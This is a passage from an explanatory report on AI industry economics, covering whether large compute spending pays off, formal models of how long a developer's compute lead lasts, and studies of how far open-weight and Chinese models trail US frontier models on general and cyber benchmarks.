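High spending could also be a mistake. Dubach doubts that cheaper tokens alone will ever pay for it, because prices are falling about as fast as volumes are rising, so revenue from the same uses barely grows. He argues that AI companies need money that employers now spend on wages to close the gap. Tom's Hardware argues in *The price of AI is crashing* that a developer also has little time to profit from a new capability if rivals can match it cheaply within months.

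Investors had similar worries after the third-quarter results. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together produced $36 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after investment, in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they spent $45 billion more than they took in. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and exceed their available cash by about $163 billion.

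Revenue is growing quickly too. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue rose 103 per cent year on year to $30.7 billion, and Azure's rose 48 per cent to $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Finance.ua reports that Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 per cent to $46 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew faster still, rising 14-fold.

Together, the three cloud businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, while the four companies' quarterly capital spending rose by about $94 billion. The two increases aren't directly comparable, because a data centre earns money for years. If the roughly $730 billion planned for 2026 buys assets that last five years on average, the cost would be about $146 billion a year. The increase in cloud revenue would be slightly more than that, at $157 billion, if it continued for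 a full year. That would leave very little for electricity, staff and interest, so revenue must keep growing for the investment to pay off.

Cloud revenue isn't all from AI, and AI also brings in money elsewhere, such as through advertising. Some cloud customers are themselves AI developers spending investors' money. OpenAI's loss in 2025, for example, was larger than its revenue. Until these customers can pay for compute from their own revenue, fast-growing cloud revenue is only partial evidence that AI's end users value it enough to cover the cost.

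## Who gains from cheaper training, large developers or small ones

Large investments in compute pay off more easily if they keep a developer ahead of its rivals. Better algorithms might undermine or preserve that lead.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe both outcomes with the functions introduced earlier, in which an investment *i* buys the performance *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Better chips and algorithms shift the curve on a graph of performance against investment. A given level of performance then takes less money, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and a given sum of money buys higher performance (the performance effect). Both effects describe the same shift, so an improvement that everyone can use normally brings both.

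The model has three kinds of developer: large investors that try to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little money. Their budgets stay constant, they all have the same algorithms, and each has only the capabilities of the AI models it trains itself. At first, nobody can afford to train an AI model with "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, the large investor reaches it at time 1, the moderate one at time 2 and the individual at time 3.

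Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model with Capability X would initially cost $200 million. Each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar as the year before, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third, so the cost falls by a factor of 4.2.

| Developer | Training budget | Reaches Capability X after |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | 0.5 years |
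| Moderate budget | $10 million | 2.1 years |
| Individual | $1 million | 3.7 years |

By the time the individual can afford to reach Capability X, the large investor can afford 100 times as much effective compute as it requires. The capability has spread to everyone, but the ranking of the developers hasn't changed.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large investors to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller companies to specialise. In 2023 several small models were already better than GPT-4 in niches such as finance and role-playing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides some newer evidence of specialisation. It compares developers' relative strengths in eight categories, using data from LM Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In 29 of 104 combinations of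 developer and category, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for example, did consistently well in creative writing. But the differences between developers have become smaller in recent quarters.

### How long a compute lead lasts

With physical compute *C* and algorithmic efficiency *e*, the ratio of two developers' effective compute is

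(*e*₁ · *C*₁) / (*e*₂ · *C*₂)

If both developers use the same algorithms, their algorithmic efficiencies, *e*₁ and *e*₂, are equal and cancel, so the ratio of their effective compute equals the ratio of their physical compute. A developer with ten times as many chips therefore keeps a tenfold lead in effective compute, however much the shared algorithms improve.

A ratio says little about how soon a rival will catch up with a particular model. The following conversion into time is this reference's own arithmetic. Let *g* be the annual growth in effective compute per dollar, from chips and algorithms together. A rival with a fixed budget and 1/*r* of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model when *g*^*t* = *r*, so the delay in years is

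*t* = ln *r* / ln *g*

With chips improving 1.4-fold a year:

| Annual fall in the compute needed | *g* | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 16-fold | 22.4 | 0.74 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 84 | 0.52 years | 1.0 years |

The threefold rate is the usual estimate for pre-training. The other rates are MIRI's median and weighted estimates of catch-up progress, which apply to a rival copying an existing model but are less certain.

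A shorter delay doesn't always mean a smaller gap in capability. Suppose a rival starts with a tenth of the leader's effective compute. If better algorithms raise both developers' effective compute 16-fold a year, the leader will still be ten times ahead when the rival matches its old model. The gap narrows if only followers improve at that rate, for example because they train on the leader's outputs. If the leader's effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year instead, it will have grown only about threefold when the rival matches the old model, so the gap will have shrunk from tenfold to about threefold.

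Training budgets also grow. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million in 2023, roughly 20 times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. Pilz and colleagues note that few developers can increase their spending like this, which widens the gap. Epoch AI estimates that spending on frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. If the leader's spending grows at that rate, the rival's stays flat, and algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the rival's delay in matching the leader grows from 1.6 years to 2.5 after one year and 3.3 after two. A rival that also increases its budget 3.5-fold a year can match the leader's present model in about ten months. Over a few years, a company's ability to raise money can therefore affect its position as much as any published algorithm.

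### Secret algorithms

A better algorithm can narrow or widen the gap between developers if only some of them have it. Suppose one company has three times as much compute as its rival, but only the rival knows a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3. The two then have equal effective compute. If only the larger company knew the method, it would have nine times as much effective compute as its rival.

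A secret training method loses its value once others learn or rediscover it. If a developer makes all its discoveries itself, improves its algorithms threefold a year and keeps each method from its rivals for *d* years, its lasting advantage is 3^*d*. That is 1.7-fold for a delay of six months and threefold for a year. A small developer can offset a modest shortage of chips this way, but to offset a tenfold shortage it would have to keep its methods secret, and therefore unpublished, for more than two years. When DeepSeek described the methods behind V3 and R1, companies with many more chips could use them too.

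Pilz and colleagues think unequal access more often favours large developers. These developers can hire leading researchers, and they have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which may give them more operations per dollar than their competitors get.

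Small developers can acquire capabilities without matching large developers' resources. They can pay to use a large developer's model or build on an open-weight one, such as Meta's Llama 2. But then they depend on what the large developer chooses to offer.

### Ceilings and contests

The performance effect gives little benefit to a leader that already does a task about as well as anyone needs. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a much larger model would barely improve on them. Smaller developers can still benefit from the access effect, and they gradually catch up.

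Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings, where accuracy can't rise further, from practical ones, where higher accuracy no longer helps anyone. An app that responds to a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. *When will language models be good enough?* suggests that language models may be approaching practical ceilings in areas where they already help. In its example, the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable, a recent Anthropic model, to fix a simple fault in a user interface. The model built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then wrote a two-line correction. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a stronger model can use more compute on a job without doing it better.

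A ceiling doesn't guarantee that small developers will win customers. A company that reached it first may have built its model into products people already use, as Google did when it added its chatbot Bard to its search engine and office software. It may also have lower costs because of its size.

Direct competition, unlike a performance ceiling, makes a lead more valuable, because a small difference in performance can decide who gets the whole reward. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading, where a slightly faster algorithm takes the profit, and law, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument.

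Board games allow a clean measurement. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A model with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of their games. Jones compares this to a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. The chance of winning is then

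*C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

An efficiency gain that both players share doesn't change their chances of winning, because it multiplies every term by the same factor and cancels out, as it does in the ratio of effective compute. A player with ten times the other's compute would win 91 per cent of games in this lottery, and about 95 per cent using the slope Jones measured in Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar relationship between compute and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

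Hex also has a ceiling, because more compute can't improve on perfect play. On a 9 × 9 board, Jones could train a perfect player in under three hours on one consumer graphics card. The compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. At 4.2-fold annual progress, each increase in board size would delay reaching the ceiling by about 16 months. A compute lead should therefore last longer in harder competitive fields, though nobody knows how far trading or law is from perfect play.

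### Why the gap in loss may close

Gundlach and colleagues argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that small developers will approach the frontier even if large ones keep multiplying their budgets. They compare a developer whose spending grows every year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on a training run. Both start with the same budget and have access to the same improvements in chips and algorithms.

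Let *s* be the annual growth in effective compute per dollar and *m* the annual growth in the large developer's spending. In the formula for loss introduced earlier, the minimum loss is the same for both developers and cancels. After *t* years, the gap in loss is

gap = *A* · (*s*^*t* · *C*₀)^(−*a*) − *A* · (*s*^*t* · *m*^*t* · *C*₀)^(−*a*)

Gundlach and colleagues set *s* at 3.92 (1.4 for chips times 2.8 for algorithms) and *m* at 3.57. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the initial compute *C*₀ is 10²⁰ FLOP. The exponent *a* is 0.155 and *A* is 1070. These values give:

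| Years | Large developer's spending | Its reducible loss | Meek developer's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.217 | 0.419 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.110 | 0.295 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The gap in loss opens at first because the large developer buys much more compute. But it cannot exceed the meek developer's reducible loss, which falls by about 19 per cent a year without any extra spending. Once the large developer has removed most of its own reducible loss, further spending barely lowers its loss, and the gap narrows.

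Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

*t* = ln[ln(*s* · *m*) / ln *s*] / (*a* · ln *m*)

The gap peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years. The starting budget doesn't appear in the formula. With the same growth rates, a developer that had kept to GPT-4's reported $100 million since March 2023 would have faced its widest gap in mid-2026. The scaling exponent matters much more, and with Kaplan's lower value of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

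The last row of the table also shows that the assumption is extreme, since no company can spend $113 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy, on a training run. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap changes little if spending stops growing after five years, because by then the large developer gets so little for its money.

A small gap in loss may still matter. In one test, Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 220 after 20 years. They take the increase as support for convergence. But 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two, so an ideal observer could still distinguish the models easily, though a human reader would need far more text.

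Their check against real models gave mixed results, and they call the data inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the gap between the best model overall and the best that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. But a low price for using a model doesn't mean that a small budget could have trained it, since its developer may have spent heavily on training or distilled it from a larger model. To compare training compute, they had to use parameter counts as a rough proxy, and developers disclose those only for open models. On this measure the gap appeared to be constant or growing.

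The argument also assumes both developers' models learn to predict the same human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach models skills that human text doesn't contain. They also accept that it may fail in competitive settings like Jones's games.

### Which measures converge

In 2026, a team that included all three of these researchers published a more general result. Fogelson and colleagues consider any measure of performance *P*(*C*) that is smooth and never falls as effective compute *C* rises. They call it "meek" if

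*P*(*b*^*t* · *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* · *C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

for every starting compute *C*₀ and every pair of growth rates *b* > *a* > 1. (Here *a* is the small developer's growth rate, not the scaling exponent.) Any other measure is "mighty", meaning that the large developer's lead need not disappear.

When a performance measure has a limit, the gap between a large and a small developer must shrink to zero as both approach that limit. This applies to loss, which can't fall below its minimum, and to any test marked out of 100.

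A measure without an upper limit can be meek only if it grows extremely slowly. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes if and only if

*P*(*C*) / log log *C* → 0 as *C* → ∞

The double logarithm is the boundary because it makes the gap between two exponentially growing developers settle at a constant. The logarithm of *b*^*t* · *C*₀ is *t* · log *b* + log *C*₀, which grows linearly with time. The ratio between the two developers' logarithms therefore settles at log *b* / log *a*, and taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a fixed difference. For any function that grows more slowly than log log *C*, the gap shrinks to zero.

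The proof requires that the slope of *P*, plotted against log log *C*, eventually only rises or only falls. Otherwise, a measure could stay flat for very long periods and then jump. It might grow slowly enough on average to pass the test, but the large developer would get ahead again at each jump.

Starting from 10²⁰ FLOP, doubling log log *C* would take about 10⁹²¹ FLOP. Hardly any useful measure without a limit could grow that slowly, so in practice the question is whether a measure has a limit.

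The theorem applies when the large developer's spending keeps growing faster than its rival's. The result is different if one developer simply has ten times as much compute as the other every year, which follows from the same formulas:

| Measure | Tenfold compute lead that stays constant | Compute lead that grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, or score on a fixed test | Gap shrinks to zero | Gap shrinks to zero, usually after a peak |
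| log log *C* | Gap shrinks to zero | Gap settles at a constant |
| log *C* (roughly the benchmark index) | Gap stays constant | Gap grows steadily |
| A power of *C* (task length) | One is always the same multiple of the other | The multiple keeps growing |

The classification holds even if compute doesn't grow exponentially forever. Fogelson and colleagues show that the same measures are meek if compute grows only as a power of time, although convergence then takes longer. The classification still holds when algorithmic gains depend on scale, because those gains act like faster growth in the large developer's compute. It also holds when developers keep algorithms secret, provided that shared progress never stops completely. These results describe the distant future, so the gap on a meek measure can still grow for years before it starts to close.

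### Test scores and task length

Accuracy has an upper limit and the length of task a model can complete doesn't, even though both can describe the same skill. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains the connection. Suppose that a task consists of *n* steps, and that the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The longest task it completes with probability *q* is

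*n* = log *q* / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log *q* / ε

A model that fails on 1 per cent of steps has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If it fails on 0.1 per cent, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 690 steps. On a test of single steps, this improvement looks negligible, from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Real tasks differ from this calculation because agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, and because one error can cause others.

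Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from METR, which measures the length of tasks by how long they take skilled people. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The large developer follows the long-run trend, in which the task length that a model completes half the time doubles every seven months. The small one follows the same trend at 55 per cent of the speed, since its spending doesn't grow. Their published constants give these results:

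| Years after March 2023 | Task length, large developer | Task length, small developer | Success on one-hour tasks, large | Success on one-hour tasks, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 1.9 hours | 30 minutes | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

In a calculation that Fogelson and colleagues describe as stylised, the large and small developers' models perform almost equally well on one-hour tasks after ten years. But the large developer's model can complete work that would take a person about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work, compared with less than two weeks for the small developer's model. Because the calculation is stylised, the 14,000-hour figure is not a forecast.

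This depends on whether task length keeps growing as a power of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Like Ho and colleagues in 2025, they compared models within each family to isolate the effect of compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, task length rose along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, with similar slopes for both families. A single slope accounted for 91 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Their growth rates imply that ten times the compute roughly triples task length, close to the fourfold increase implied by Ho and colleagues' index.

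The line levelled off slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the balance between model size and data differed between models. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the share of the variation that a single slope accounted for rose to 95 per cent. They inferred most of the task lengths from benchmark scores, and measured the rest less carefully than METR normally does. The evidence supports a power law over the range they tested, but doesn't rule out a limit on task length.

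### What customers and governments value

The right measure depends on what people want from AI. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so a cheaper model will do once the code is nearly always correct. The other wants to hand over the longest project the AI can complete reliably, and will keep paying for a better model. Similarly, if a customer cares about each further tenfold reduction in errors, such as from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the value of accuracy has no upper limit, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%.

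Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a large computer has no advantage over a phone against human players. But when two chess programs play each other, more compute can still decide the result.

Raman and colleagues found that language models' scores on LM Arena have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth fell by 53 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled. Part of the narrowing may be because people who vote on ordinary questions can no longer see much difference between models. The data also don't directly test the argument that developers with small budgets will catch up with large ones, because they don't include training budgets, and many of the developers near the top may be large spenders themselves.

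Customers still prefer models close to the frontier. On the OpenRouter marketplace, models within 150 Arena points of the leader accounted for 70 per cent of the tokens that Raman and colleagues could match to an Arena score. A model 150 points behind would win about 30 per cent of votes against the leader. Usage spread across more companies between January 2025 and August 2026, when the effective number of developers (a count weighted by their market shares) rose 2.7-fold. Customers on this marketplace seem to want a model that is nearly the best, and a growing number of developers can supply one. These customers may not be typical, since they can easily switch models.

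Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue the most important measure because it pays for the compute. Large developers can continue to outspend everyone else if the revenue from longer tasks keeps growing. But if customers stop paying more for better models, these developers can't keep increasing their budgets, and the compute gap may shrink.

Some capabilities that governments care about have a clear threshold. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, the harm is possible whether or not a better model exists. Limiting a rival's compute can only delay the rival from reaching that threshold, as long as its chips and algorithms keep improving. In cyber conflict, the number of targets an attacker can reach and how quickly it adapts to defenders may matter more than any threshold, and neither has an obvious upper limit. A developer with more compute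 might also run many more copies of its model to find and repair weaknesses. Pilz and colleagues suggest this could preserve much of its advantage even after a smaller rival has an equally capable model.

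## Whether the developers with the most compute have led

Outside researchers have estimated the training compute of hundreds of models and compared the models' scores on the same benchmarks. Their data can be used to test whether compute decides who leads. If it does, the developers with the most compute should have the best models, and a developer with a tenth as much should be far behind.

### How much of the difference compute explains

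Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the effects of compute and technique in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, corrected for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + β · log₁₀ *C* + *period* + *developer* + *remainder*

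Here *y* is the score, *C* is training compute, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures improvements that all developers adopt over time. The developer term captures whatever lets one company get more from the same compute than others do, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model. The researchers estimate β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

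| Share of the differences in performance | All 809 models | 122 models from ten major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
| Shared progress and developer technique together | 21% | 19% |
| Specific to the model | 47% | 36% |

Developer technique alone accounts for 14 to 18 per cent of the differences. Compute matters more in the equation than either kind of technique, but it explains less than half of the differences.

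Mertens and colleagues attribute a much larger share of the very best models' performance to compute, 80 to 90 per cent. They compared the scores of the top models at the start and end of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, and split the change into its sources. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Growth in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer technique 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3.

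This result depends on a 5,000-fold increase in compute between the two models, but both the choice of starting model and the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 are doubtful. The comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, relies on LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of closed models. If GPT-4.5 had ten times the compute of GPT-4, as the Llama comparison described earlier assumed, the figure would be about 2 × 10²⁶. Using that figure in the same formula lowers compute's contribution from 2.9 to about 1.9 and removes most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency. Compute would still contribute more than anything else. It also remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left out every estimate from LifeArchitect.ai, but that check excludes the large closed models, which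 matter most in judging who leads.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure also describes how the best models improved over about two years, when compute grew enormously. Leading rivals at any one time have much more similar amounts of compute, so technique can decide which of them is ahead. Among models from the same developer and period, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match those at the 90th. Differences within that range could cancel out a tenfold lead in compute. But the sample exaggerates the spread between serious rivals, because 770 of the models are versions of 211 base models, and many are variants tuned for a particular purpose.

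The differences between companies are hard to estimate. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about twice as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to show that they had any advantage over small developers.

Technique clearly mattered below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to that fall. The study leaves out reasoning models, which have improved fastest since late 2024. When the researchers added the ten they had excluded, they found that progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute.

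### What the largest budgets have bought

No developer with a small budget has led the field. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as the only companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model now takes. But it judges that the last three have had little success from that spending.

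The scores below all come from the edition of the index that Epoch AI published in May 2026, because scores shift between editions.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Unknown | 147.3 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
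| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | Unknown | 155.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | Unknown | 156.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | Unknown | 157.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | Unknown | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | Unknown | 159.4 |

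xAI is the clearest case against the view that compute decides the ranking. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked the company's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. Yet Grok 4, with the highest estimated compute in the table, only drew level with o3. GPT-5, released a month later with far less compute, scored 2.6 points more. Kimi K2.5 passed Grok 4 within seven months, using about 1 per cent as much. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. But even if Grok 4 used several times less compute than Epoch AI thinks, it would still have used far more than Kimi K2.5.

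Second Thoughts blames departures of key staff at xAI, and dysfunction and changes of leadership at Meta. Its verdict on Meta looks too harsh on this index, because Meta's spending had brought it close to the lead. Muse Spark scored 2.6 points less than GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released the month before. That gap is about two months' progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The verdict on Google depends even more on the measure. Fewer than 1 per cent of respondents to an informal survey cited by Second Thoughts preferred Google's Gemini for coding, but on this index Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released the same month.

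Even between the two most successful companies, the one that spent more on compute hasn't always led. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, less than half of OpenAI's projected $9 billion. According to Second Thoughts, insiders largely agreed by early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered most, before OpenAI caught up that spring.

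The developer with the most chips may not use the most for research. Second Thoughts reports that xAI couldn't make use of its first large data centre, Colossus 1, and was handing it to Anthropic. Meta has used chips to target advertising with AI, and Anthropic needs them to serve a fast-growing number of users. GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI supported it with a larger research budget. The best test would compare each company's total research compute with its place on the index, year by year. Epoch AI says it doesn't have enough data on total budgets to do this, and even the compute used in the training run is unknown for nearly all the closed models of 2026.

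Part of the leaders' spending is also a result of their lead, because early success attracts investors, customers and skilled staff. The record is therefore better evidence that a developer needs a very large budget to lead than that the developer with the largest budget will lead.

Companies with fewer chips say they are held back. DeepSeek's chief executive said his problem was the ban on advanced chips. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", although the quoted remark doesn't mention chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which quotes him, calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that DeepSeek would stay near the frontier only if it could get many more chips. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a partial test of that prediction. Epoch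 AI estimates that it took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, hardly more than R1 eleven months earlier. It scored 3.5 points lower than GPT-5, which was by then four months old.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag as the time since the best models reached the follower's present score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower will need to reach today's best score. People often want to know the forward-looking lag, but it requires a forecast. If the leader speeds up, a follower can be only four months behind by the backward-looking measure and still need much longer to match the leader's newest models.

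In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the top models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. At a steady 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The lag can be shorter than that because progress comes in jumps. A follower may match a four-month-old model just as a new release raises the top score. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

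These lags come from public benchmarks, which developers can train for. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these services may make the models perform worse.

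Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, fitted trends to METR's data on task length and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. In Mozilla's fit, the task length that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about a year. But the lag on Epoch AI's index grew slightly between the two studies. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy.

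Cyber skills are harder to judge from ordinary benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested them directly. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on networks, including a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these simulations as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

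AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them and they lack the active defenders a real attacker would face. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them. The comparison doesn't test whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen.

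Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that those jumps are harder to match. When AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had likewise found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on cyber than the strongest closed US models, though probably the best open-weight model at its release. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that K3 rivalled the leading US models on key benchmarks ten weeks after Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, but those benchmarks don't contradict his estimate about cyber.

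Later estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones also vary. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used Epoch AI's separate cyber index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) counted the days from when a closed model reached a score to when the first open-weight model matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, or about three months, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, or about six.

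| What was compared | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general index | To October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, task length | To September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
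| GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Mid-2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

All of these lags are well below the 1.6 years predicted earlier for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and threefold annual progress. In that calculation, the rival's budget stayed fixed and it got no help from the leader. In practice, followers have increased their training compute nearly as fast as the leaders and have learned a great deal from them.

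### How followers catch up without equal compute

Published methods are the simplest source of help for smaller developers, but large developers can read the same papers, so a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers invent better methods faster. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, produced transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, although a shortage of chips gives smaller developers a reason to try risky ideas that save compute.

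Followers can also reconstruct methods that a leader keeps secret. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half the compute, but its system scored 80 on the standard test, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of o1. One of them, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of o1's total, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

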